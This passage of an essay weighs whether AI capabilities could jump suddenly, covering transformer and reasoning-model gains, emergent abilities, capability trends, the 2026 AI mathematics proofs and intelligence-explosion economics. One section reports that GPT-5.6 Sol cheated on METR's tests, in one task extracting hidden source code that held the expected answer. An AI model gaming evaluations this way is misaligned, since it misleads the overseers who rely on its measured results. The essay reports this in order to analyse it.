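The transformer's 77x gain was large for a single idea. Computing budgets were growing 4.1x a year, so it equaled about three years of growth in computing power. Gundlach and colleagues set out to explain an estimate that methods were also improving 2.8x a year. If that estimate is right, the gain equaled a little under two years of growth in effective compute. Adoption also took time. OpenAI's first GPT model and Google's BERT, both transformers, followed in 2018, and LSTMs had largely disappeared from the frontier by 2020. The transformer changed the whole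 field, but its gain was far smaller than the ten-year jump that AI Impacts calls substantial.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run. Suppose the loss above the floor falls as C^−a for the old method and as C^−b for the new one, where C is computing power and b is larger than a. Setting the two losses equal shows that the new method's advantage grows in proportion to

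C^(1 − a/b)

If a were 0.06 and b were 0.09, the advantage would grow as the cube root of C, so a thousand times more computing power would multiply it by ten.

Gundlach and colleagues found such a difference in slope between LSTMs and transformers, but hardly any between early and modern transformers. They removed later improvements, such as better ways of encoding word order, from a small transformer one at a time, and each removal changed the computation needed by less than a factor of two. The improvements also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the switch from LSTMs, predicted a total gain of 21.7x, but all the changes together gave 7.9x.

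They then extrapolated to the budgets of 2023. Replacing LSTMs with early transformers contributes 352x, dividing the budget between weights and text as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended contributes 3.7x, and everything else they included contributes 2.6x. The product is about 3,360x, compared with the 22,000x an earlier study estimated for 2012 to 2023. The remaining 6.5x could come from better data or from many small improvements that they didn't test.

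On this account, much of what looked like a steady stream of inventions was one invention whose benefit grew with computing power. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of increasingly large transformers of the same design. The efficiency of these models improves about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against ordinary transformers.

Better algorithms may add little without more computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme version of this idea, in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If A and T are both 100, capability is 10,000. Doubling A alone changes nothing, because T is still 100, while doubling both gives 40,000. In this model, a laboratory that suddenly found much better algorithms would have to build data centers before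 it could benefit. It might also fail to recognize them, because a method that works better only at large scale can look mediocre in a small experiment.

The same reasoning is less reassuring about a new design with a steeper slope than the transformer's. It would arrive when budgets were already very large, so more of its advantage would be available at once than in 2017. A gain of 352x would skip about a year and a half of progress at 52x a year, or two and a half years at 10x a year.

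The evidence for these slopes is thin. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the study behind the 22,000x figure, tested for changes in slope and found them negligible. Gundlach and colleagues measured the slopes more directly, but Epoch AI objects that their LSTM runs used under 10¹⁷ operations and that they extrapolated as far as 10²³. They also point out that nobody has tuned LSTMs at large scale as thoroughly as transformers, so better settings could narrow the gap. Epoch AI adds that models improved in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than a dependence on scale does.

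Even if the pattern is real, it may not always hold. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that researchers found methods suited to large scales because they kept getting more computing power. With a fixed supply, they might have looked for different methods.

### Training models to reason

OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. During training, a reasoning model attempts many problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming. Reinforcement learning then adjusts its weights to make the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. The model also uses more computing power when it answers, because it first writes out its reasoning.

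Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated how much training compute an ordinary GPT model would need to match a reasoning model, using a curve fitted to ordinary GPT models' test scores and training compute. On a set of hard science questions, OpenAI's o1 did as well as its likely predecessor, GPT-4o, would have done with about nine times more training compute. Across several models and tests, the estimates ranged from 1x to 100x and centered on 10x, though the reasoning models probably used less than 20% more training compute. A comparison of Anthropic's Claude with and without extended thinking suggested that the new training and the longer thinking contributed about equally.

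A tenfold gain equals 1.4 years of growth in training compute, or about seven months of growth in effective compute at 52x a year. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes this gain as comparable to the transformer's on some benchmarks. That is hard to compare with the 77x that Gundlach and colleagues found, because they measured loss instead of test scores. About a tenth of the tests showed almost no improvement, and reasoning helped little with writing fiction or working out where a photograph was taken.

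The gain also requires more computing power. Claude wrote 10 to 20 times more text when it used extended thinking, and *Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference* emphasizes that the extra computing is needed every time someone uses the model. A data center can give better answers this way, but far fewer of them. That would matter for a breakout, because part of what would make one dangerous or useful is a large number of AI systems working at once.

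Reasoning training spread much faster than the transformer. By January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, which scored close to o1. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* reports an estimate that R1's reinforcement learning cost about $1 million, a fifth of the cost of training the underlying model. OpenAI's successor to o1, o3, used ten times as much reasoning compute and came out four months later.

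Developers could move so quickly because reasoning training was new and used only a small part of the computing power they already had. The unused part was a modest compute overhang. Suppose the computing power for reasoning training starts at a hundredth of a frontier model's total and grows tenfold every four months, while the total grows fourfold a year. Reasoning training would catch up after about ten months, and could then grow only as fast as the total. Epoch AI expected this slowdown in 2025 and thought that progress in abilities might slow with it. But so far, its capability index has risen in a straight line since the first reasoning models.

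The faster pace has mattered more than the initial jump. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of ability. On three of them, the best fit was a one-off jump when reasoning models appeared, followed by progress two to three times faster than before. On Epoch AI's capability index, the lead over the old trend had grown to almost three years by November 2026. The fourth measure, a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The other three focus on mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers automatically and laboratories have concentrated their training.

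This is the best recent example of a new method lifting AI above its trend, but most of that lead built up publicly over two years as several companies released successive models.

### An undiscovered kind of AI

In 2025 Byrnes argued that superintelligence could arrive much more abruptly. He expects someone to find a new kind of learning algorithm that works like the human brain. He thinks it would become superintelligent within two years of first doing anything impressive, possibly in a single training run, and would need so little computing power that tens of thousands of groups could afford to build it.

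He believes language models will never reach superintelligence, however much developers add to them, but he doesn't argue for this. He thinks their power comes almost entirely from imitating human text, which gives them no obvious way to go far beyond what people already know, and he says they won't manage to found and run a billion-dollar company. The natural reply is that reinforcement learning needs only a way to check answers, which proof checkers and working programs provide. The proofs that AI systems found in 2026 support this reply, at least in mathematics, since nobody had written those proofs for a model to imitate. If language models do reach superintelligence, they may well do so before any rival.

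Byrnes cites the brain as evidence that a better algorithm exists. The human cortex has about 100 million similar units, and its design has to fit into a fairly small genome. Yet that design, without modification, let people invent farming, computers and rockets. Critics answer that the rest of the brain also matters, and that a short genome can still produce an intricate learning system. They add that several alternatives to the transformer match it without clearly beating it, which suggests that most gains come from scale. His defenders reply that these designs may all share the same limitation. The brain proves that another route to general intelligence exists, but not that this route is simple enough for a small group to find.

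Computing power is central to the argument. Byrnes guesses that a single gaming chip could train and run such an AI at human level, with 1,000 times less training compute than language models used in 2022. One objection is that storing the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections at one byte each would take 100 terabytes, thousands of times the memory of a gaming chip. A less extreme estimate puts the computation in a human lifetime at about 3 × 10²³ operations. A gaming chip that performs 10¹⁴ operations a second would need almost a century for that, but the computation would cost about $200,000 at today's prices.

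So even if Byrnes is wrong about the gaming chip, existing hardware would be enough for a brain-like algorithm. The largest known data center has the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips and, at full speed, could perform 3 × 10²³ operations in a few minutes. If such an algorithm existed, the overhang would be far larger than the one behind reasoning training.

Byrnes also expects the last steps to be easy, taking between zero and thirty person-years of research. He argues that an AI that learns from scratch has to do most of the hard work before it is useful, so whatever brings it to human level should carry it further. A common objection, which he associates with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, is that developers would use machines' advantages, such as speed and large numbers of copies, well before the algorithm matched a human. Weaker versions would then be valuable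 early, and progress would look gradual. Byrnes replies that gradual progress would require a bottleneck that is slow to remove, and he can't see what it would be.

He finds some support in the history of language models, though he doesn't consider it strong evidence. If learning algorithms have improved less than tenfold since the transformer, the first good version of an idea is already close to the best one, and a new idea would need little refinement. The same history also counts against his view, because ChatGPT came five years after the transformer and took at least 10,000 times more training compute. He answers that an AI that needs little computing power would skip that increase, which depends on the premise that little is needed.

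Byrnes has to explain why nobody has found the algorithm, given the money at stake. He concedes that very profitable technologies rarely appear out of nowhere, but points to exceptions such as Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases. He expects the new approach to attract little attention or money until it can do things that language models can't. Skeptics reply that decades of neuroscience haven't found the algorithm, and they see no special reason to expect it in the next ten years. Byrnes himself says that nobody knows how the cortex works and that simulations based on existing theories are unimpressive toys, so his case is a projection with no working system to support it.

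Greater efficiency alone would not produce the breakout Byrnes describes. The largest training runs now exceed 10²⁶ operations. A method that matched them with 3 × 10²³ would be about 300 times more efficient, equal to a year and a half of progress on a trend of 52x a year. Skipping ten years on that trend would take a gain of about 10¹⁷x. A new method could cause a jump that large only if it brought abilities that present models could not gain from any amount of extra computing power, and Byrnes does not defend his claim that it would.

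## Whether neural network capabilities jump

Ordinary neural networks sometimes seem to gain an ability all at once as developers make them larger, even while their loss falls smoothly. If the abilities that make up superintelligence appeared this suddenly, and together, a routine training run could cause a breakout without a new algorithm.

### Emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, and argued that nobody can predict such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models. In a typical test, a model reads a few solved examples and then answers a new question. On many tasks, models did no better than chance up to a certain size and far better above it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists multi-step reasoning and specialized programming tasks as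 examples of emergent abilities.

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the tests. Tests often give credit only for a completely correct answer. Suppose a task takes ten steps, the model must get them all right, and its mistakes are independent. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, of such tasks. At 90% per step it completes 35%, and at 99% it completes 90%. A plot of completed tasks alone shows an ability appearing almost from nothing, even though the accuracy per step rises steadily. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes the general claim that nonlinear or discontinuous measures make abilities look emergent, while linear or continuous ones show smooth, predictable change.

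A pass mark can also make steady improvement look like a jump. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a hidden score that rises by a fixed amount each time a model's size is multiplied by ten. If the test reports only whether the score exceeds a threshold, models with 10 billion and 100 billion weights may both fail and one with a trillion may pass, even though the score rose by the same amount at each step.

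Scoring doesn't explain every jump, though. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) gave two multiple-choice exams to snapshots of models saved during training. It scored them by accuracy and by two continuous measures: the probability the model gave to the correct answer, and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the model's probabilities. All three improved sharply only after the training loss had fallen below a certain level.

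*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained many copies of a small network to add numbers, each with a different random seed, and tested them on numbers of lengths not seen in training. It scored each copy by its largest loss on any single token, a continuous stand-in for whether every digit was correct. The copies still fell into separate clusters. So chance partly decides whether a network of a given size has such an ability, and two laboratories training the same design could get different results.

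These findings are compatible with smooth scaling laws. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found that single abilities arise sharply even when measured by the probability of the correct token. It supports other researchers' explanation that a network learns many separate skills, each suddenly, and the total loss averages over all of them. If a network learns a thousand skills at scattered times and each lowers the loss by a thousandth of the total drop, the loss curve looks smooth.

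Some thresholds can be proved. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) studies a retrieval task that a transformer can solve at a given difficulty only if it has a minimum number of layers, and changing how the task is scored doesn't remove this threshold.

Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation fits many reported jumps but not all of them. Even a real jump in one skill would not be a breakout, which would need thousands of skills to jump together. That could happen if they all depended on one missing component. There is some evidence that skills share components. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* cites a study by Lu and colleagues that explains supposedly emergent abilities as a combination of memory, knowledge of language and learning from examples in the prompt. But nobody has shown that present models are only one component short of superintelligence.

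### Smooth progress with sudden effects

The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) discusses whether an ability should still count as emergent if it looks abrupt on an all-or-nothing measure but smooth on a finer one. The all-or-nothing measure is often the right one for judging AI's practical effects, because one fatal bug stops a program from running and one false step invalidates a proof.

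Longer tasks make the effect stronger. Over a hundred steps, a model with 95% accuracy per step succeeds 0.6% of the time, one with 99% accuracy succeeds 37% of the time, and one with 99.9% accuracy succeeds 90% of the time. An employer who needs the whole task done would have no use for the first model and might rely heavily on the third. The curve is less steep for real agents because they can notice and fix their own mistakes, so their errors aren't independent.

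Automatic checking can also produce a sudden gain. Suppose a model finds a correct proof in only 1% of attempts, but a program can reliably recognize it. With 300 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 95%. A model that looks useless when tested on a single attempt can therefore be very useful to someone with a proof checker and enough computing power.

### How often technologies jump

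AI Impacts has the largest collection of historical jumps. The group started with about ninety suggestions of changes that might have been discontinuous, many of them answers to questions it had posted on Facebook and Quora (AI Impacts, 2019). It then examined 21 cases and 38 trends within them, and counted how many years of ordinary progress each advance in a trend skipped.

AI Impacts found that 20 of the 38 trends had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 15 had at least one of a hundred years or more. It found 88 jumps of at least ten years in all, including 39 of at least a hundred years.

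That makes jumps look common, but people suggested these cases because they remembered something dramatic. More than half is therefore a poor estimate for a technology picked at random, and probably much too high. The past trends were also often unclear. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history* separates jumps that clearly broke a trend from 48 others that followed a record too patchy to extrapolate with confidence. It describes much of the data as somewhat unreliable, but the broad outlines as likely to hold. The first nuclear weapons are among the clear cases because they released far more energy per kilogram than any earlier explosive.

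A jump equal to a century of progress is also much easier in a slow field. If a measure improves by 0.5% a year, a gain of about 65% equals a hundred years of progress. Although the historical record is good evidence that large jumps happen, it is weak evidence that a field moving as fast as AI will have a jump equal to decades of progress.

### Recent trends in AI

If AI had recently left its trend, Epoch AI's capability index ought to show it. The index has recently risen 14 points a year, so a jump of ten years' progress would be 140 points, three and a half times the frontier's total gain since GPT-4 in March 2023. None of the 13 record-setting models since September 2024 scored more than two points above the fitted line, which is less than two months of progress.

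A line lies close to the points it was fitted to, so a later model is a fairer test of the trend. The last record-setting model in the fit came out in June 2026. A newer OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, then took the lead with a score of 166, as Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The line reaches 166 in late September 2026, and its 90% prediction interval includes that score on any date from late May to late December. Astra was close to the trend overall, but its results varied by subject. It set a record of 170 on mathematics but scored 164 on software engineering, below the 167 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

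Some evidence suggests that capabilities do jump. OpenAI's announcement of Astra quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests how well models cope with unfamiliar problems, calling the model "a meaningful step change in frontier-model performance". Kamradt's foundation did the testing. Epoch AI's line also leaves out Claude Mythos Preview. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on Anthropic's report about that model, describes how Anthropic split its own version of the index at an earlier model and compared the slopes before and after. The later slope was between 1.86 and 4.28 times steeper, depending on where Anthropic split the line, and such a wide range is weak evidence about the size of the change. Most of the benchmarks were also too easy for the model, which makes its score uncertain.

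The best-known measure of AI agents is the task time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it is calculated by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. METR times skilled professionals on most of the tasks in a set of more than a hundred, mainly in software. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the human working time, and the 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. For GPT-5 that was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, though this is not a sharp cutoff. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

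Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially. In January, METR (2026) estimated that they had doubled every 109 days since 2024 on its old tasks and every 89 days on a larger new set. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that after METR corrected an error, its fit for the period since 2023 gave a doubling time of 129 days (95% interval 104 to 158). Doubling times of 129 and 89 days mean growth of about 7x and 17x a year, so the trend that a jump would have to break is uncertain.

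In November 2025, METR estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon at 2 hours and 42 minutes and called it an on-trend improvement. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a corrected estimate of about 12 hours. That is 4.4 times as long after eleven weeks, while a doubling time of 129 days predicts 1.5 times. If both figures are accurate, the difference equals a little over six months of extra progress at the trend rate. But the figures come from different versions of the test, and METR's range for the earlier model was 75 to 350 minutes, so measurement error could account for much of the difference.

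The measure then became nearly useless with GPT-5.6 Sol, because the result depends on how METR counts the model's attempts to cheat. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with its standard setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The last column below compares each figure with a trend that starts at Opus 4.6's 12 hours and doubles every 129 days. The trend predicts about 27 hours by July 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol.

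| How METR counts cheating | 50% time horizon | Compared with the trend |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 months behind |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 6 months ahead |
| As success | over 270 hours | over 14 months ahead |

METR considers none of these figures robust. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. It also warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. On the 129-day trend, frontier models reached that limit around the end of March 2026. Since then, the measure cited most often in arguments about sudden progress has been unable to detect a jump.

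One smaller measure did rise well above its trend. *Think Fast*, which used data up to April 2026, studied how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Its median forecast was that the 50% time horizon without written reasoning could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra at probably 15 to 40 minutes already, roughly two to four years ahead of that forecast. The estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly all the tasks, but it agrees with the 30 minutes that the UK's AI Security Institute found on mathematics alone. This is the best candidate in the recent data for a real step above trend. But models can normally write out their reasoning, which may be why the step barely shows in the general index.

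### The mathematics of autumn 2026

Mathematics is the hardest case for anyone who expects gradual progress. In mid-2025, the headline news was that models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students (djbinder, 2026, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*). According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, an OpenAI model settled a somewhat famous conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points in May 2026, and OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem that September. The Navier–Stokes problem concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of seven Millennium Prize problems, each with a $1 million reward.

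On October 6 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results at once. The blogger thezvi reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company had asked a single internal model to try about 4,000 problems, mostly with one prompt each. The model used an average of three hours' worth of computing per solution, and the results fell into 372 families. One result was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns puzzles in which each rule links two variables, so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. If all the rules can hold at once, the puzzle is easy to solve, because guessing one value determines everything connected to it. The conjecture says that it is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, to tell a puzzle where nearly all the rules can hold from one where hardly any can. The proof therefore limits how well any efficient program can approximate the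 answers to many optimization problems, unless every problem in NP can be solved efficiently.

Another result was the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. The Riemann hypothesis of 1859 is that all the important points where the zeta function equals zero lie on a single line. The positions of these zeros govern how the prime numbers are distributed. Mathematicians had only been able to exclude zeros from a region that keeps narrowing farther up. The quasi-Riemann result excludes them from a strip of constant width. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have since unpacked this proof, unlike other recent AI proofs.

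On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean, and independent groups confirmed it the next day. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, Alpöge chose the approach and steered towards a simpler version of the problem that he understood. Claude then "far outpaced" him, in his words, and supplied key steps.

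Almost nobody had forecast this. Understanding AI reports that expert forecasters interviewed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a 10% chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes a comment in which the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky says that, one week before the proof, forecasters still expected it in 2035. The quasi-Riemann proof was more than a month old by then.

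The proof came nine to twenty-four years earlier than these forecasts predicted. That does not establish a discontinuity, meaning a departure from the earlier trend, because the forecasters may have extrapolated the trend badly. Several earlier results pointed towards a surge in mathematics. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports scores on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a demanding mathematics test. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, scored below 10%, GPT-5.5 reached about 75% in April 2026, and Claude Fable 5 reached 88% in June.

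Progress on the general index was smooth over the same months. Epoch AI relates the index to each benchmark with an S-shaped curve, on which a small rise in the index can bring a large rise in the score. Opus 4.5 stood at 150 on the index and Fable 5 at 162.5. An S-shaped curve through their two scores would put GPT-5.5, at 158.7, at about 67%, not far from its actual 75%. On that curve, a frontier that gains 14 points a year takes the test from 10% to 90% in about eleven months. (The comparison is rough, because the 88% comes from a corrected version of the test.)

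Open problems may work in the same way. Suppose the difficulty of 4,000 open problems follows a bell curve, and a model solves every problem below its own level. A model three standard deviations below the average difficulty solves about 5 problems, while a model two below solves 91 and a model one below solves 635. Equal steps in ability therefore produce increasingly large gains in the number of problems solved. The real total, 372 families, lies between the last two figures. OpenAI also published everything on one day, which made the rise look sharper than it was. And since the model mostly needed one prompt and a few hours of computing per solution, some of its ability may have existed for a while before anyone tested it.

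Progress on the most famous problems, however, shows a large jump. Mathematicians solved only one of the seven Millennium problems between 2000, when the Clay Mathematics Institute named them, and the summer of 2026. Two more were then solved within about three months. At the earlier rate of one problem per 26 years, those two represent 52 years of progress, which AI Impacts would call a substantial discontinuity if it accepted the trend. But one solved problem is hardly enough to establish a trend, and similarly patchy records made 48 of AI Impacts' historical cases unclear.

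Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* quotes Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, who calls the Riemann proof "several orders of magnitude more shocking" than the quasi-Riemann result. Keating says the earlier proof combined ideas that people had already tried out, but at first glance he thinks the later one is very different. If he is right, AI went from assembling known ideas to finding new ones in six weeks, and smooth improvement past a threshold doesn't explain that very well. But the mathematician Alessandro Maria Masullo had been working on a separate proof without AI. His manuscript of more than 900 pages has problems, by his own account, and is far from ready. Still, it suggests the hypothesis may have been closer to being proved than its reputation implied.

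The evidence better fits steady progress crossing a threshold than a jump above trend. Earlier results pointed towards the surge, rival teams at OpenAI and Anthropic were making similar advances, and the general index stayed near its trend line. This conclusion is tentative because the October and November proofs came from internal models, which no public index has measured.

The surge was also narrow. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index, on tasks taken from the institute's own work. None met the standard the institute sets for its employees. Understanding AI suggests that models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Yudkowsky takes the proof as a warning because he expects the same methods to make AI very good at anything with a definite test,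 including building better AI.

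## Neural networks that do AI research

Neural networks could also cause a breakout without a single great discovery, by speeding up the research that improves them. I. J. Good made this argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* quotes his conclusion that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

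*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* argues that even a machine that designs its own successors might slow down if ideas become harder to find. For example, developers can remove duplicated text from their training data only once, and the next improvement of the same size will probably take more work. A machine that is twice as good at research may therefore still need longer to find that next improvement.

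### A race between effort and difficulty

Economists reduce the question to one number, the returns to research, r. Let E be all the research effort so far and A the efficiency of AI software. The model assumes that

A ∝ Eʳ

so each doubling of cumulative effort gives r doublings of efficiency. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, and research goes twice as fast. But the next doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the last one. Dividing the extra effort by the extra speed gives

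time for the next doubling = 2^((1−r)/r) × time for the last one

Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes six months. If r is 1.5, the second needs 1.59 times as much effort, but research runs twice as fast, so it takes 0.79 times as long, or 4.8 months. The third takes 3.8 months and the fourth 3. The total approaches 29 months as the doublings continue, so in theory efficiency becomes infinite at that point. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 1.35 times as long as the one before, and ten of them take almost 27 years. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes six months.

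Software can't become infinitely efficient, so the size of the explosion depends on where the gains stop. With r at 1.5, ten doublings (a gain of about 1,000x) take 26 months instead of 60 at a steady pace, which skips almost three years. Skipping ten years would take 25 doublings, or a gain of 33 million times, and the last five would have to happen within six days. The model is hard to believe at that point, since a single large training run takes longer than that. If software could only match the brain's efficiency, a gain of perhaps 300x, there would be about eight doublings left, and the explosion would skip about two years. Nobody knows how far past the brain software could go.

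The starting speed matters as much as r. If the arrival of AI researchers quadrupled research effort overnight, each duration in the example would shrink to a quarter, and the 29 months would become seven. A fast start also speeds up progress when r is below 1. With r at 0.7 and the same fourfold start, the first five doublings take 15 months instead of 30 before progress falls below its old pace. So r below 1 rules out a runaway but not a burst that puts AI more than a year ahead of its trend.

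### Estimates of the returns to research

When growth is steady, r is the logarithmic growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research effort. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the computation needed for a fixed task falls by a factor of about 2.51 a year, while the staff of the leading laboratories grows by a factor of 2.36, so r is about 1.07. The paper compares this with earlier estimates by Ege Erdil and colleagues for computer chess, by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for language models and computer vision, and by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, also for computer vision. The last column below applies the formula to each central estimate, again assuming that the first doubling takes six months.

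| Estimate | Field | r | Range | Time until runaway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | never |
| *Efficiency vs Capability* | AI models on fixed tasks | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 11 years |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 4.6 years |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 3.8 years |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 1.8 years |

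Most of the debate is about whether r is above or below 1, but a value just above 1 gives a runaway so slow that it would hardly count as a breakout. Progress would be sudden only if r were about as high as the language model estimate, or higher.

The most developed case for acceleration comes from the research institute Forethought. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in 2025 that r probably lies between 1 and 4, so progress could speed up once AI fully automated AI research, even without more chips. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) also considered the initial speed-up and the distance to the limits of software. They guessed that a software intelligence explosion had about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten.

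All these figures depend on how fast software improves, which is the least certain number in the subject. If staff grows 2.36x a year, r would be anywhere from 0.8 to 4.6 across Epoch AI's range of 2x to 50x for software progress, and 2.7 at its best guess of 10x. But Epoch AI's measure includes gains in what models can do, while the 1.07 figure covers only doing the same tasks more cheaply. Counting staff alone also leaves out the chips that run experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* includes them, puts the growth of both research effort and software efficiency at 3x a year, and gets r = 1.

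### Experiments need chips

If a laboratory suddenly had a million AI researchers but no extra chips, most of them might have to wait for experiments to finish. Whether that would stop an intelligence explosion depends on how well the researchers' thinking can replace computing power. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. At σ = 0, thinking and computing power work only in fixed proportions, and extra researchers add nothing. Above 1, extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, for instance by designing better experiments or testing ideas on small models.

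Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what each case implies. If σ is above 1, progress runs away when r is above 1, as in the simple model. If σ is below 1, the fixed stock of chips caps research effort, and progress runs away only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. If σ is exactly 1, r has to exceed 1 / (1 − γ), where γ is the weight of computing power in research, so an r of 1.5 is enough only if γ is below a third.

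Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from yearly data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies used far more of it per employee. Their first version gives σ = 2.58, which means that computing power and researchers can easily replace each other. Their second version instead counts the experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest model. Those models grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive relative to pay, even as chips got cheaper. This version gives σ = −0.10, which is indistinguishable from zero and means that researchers can't replace experiments at all.

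The data are too thin to choose between the two versions. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company in every year used a third as much computing power for research as for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI used about nine times as much for experiments as for final training runs that year. If the true ratio was constant, getting it wrong wouldn't change the result. If it shifted over the years, the result would change, and this would weaken the pessimistic version most.

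Much therefore depends on how well small experiments predict the performance of large models. Small experiments predicted GPT-4's final loss well, but they could have led a laboratory to underrate the transformer. Plausibly, AI systems doing research with too few chips would be good at making existing methods more efficient but bad at finding a new architecture as important as the transformer.

More chips would loosen the limit, and better AI earns money that pays for them. This loop is slower than the software loop because it requires building factories and data centers. It also meets political resistance. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a count of at least 20 American data center projects that developers canceled in the first three months of 2026 after local opposition.

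### Tasks that resist automation

The simple model also treats research effort as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers always equal a strong one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* calls this implausible, because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper therefore separates efficiency, the amount of research a chip can do on tasks AI has mastered, from capability, the share of research tasks AI can do.

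If AI does most tasks at almost no cost, the remaining human tasks hold everything else up. Let h be the share of the work that only people can do. Even with unlimited AI labor, research can then go at most

(1/h)^(1/(1−σ))

times as fast as people could manage alone, where σ now measures how well one task can replace another. If people still have to do a tenth of the work and no task can replace another, the limit is 10x. With the paper's preferred value, σ = 0.61, it is about 370x, so a small human share needn't prevent a very large acceleration.

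The human share should also shrink as AI improves. To estimate how fast, the paper assumes that an AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that is longer. It combines the growth of METR's time horizons with the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, and finds that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. After excluding growth from more computing power, it calculates that each doubling of research effort raises the human limit about 11-fold. Self-sustaining progress needs the limit only to double each time, so tasks that resist automation look like the smaller obstacle.

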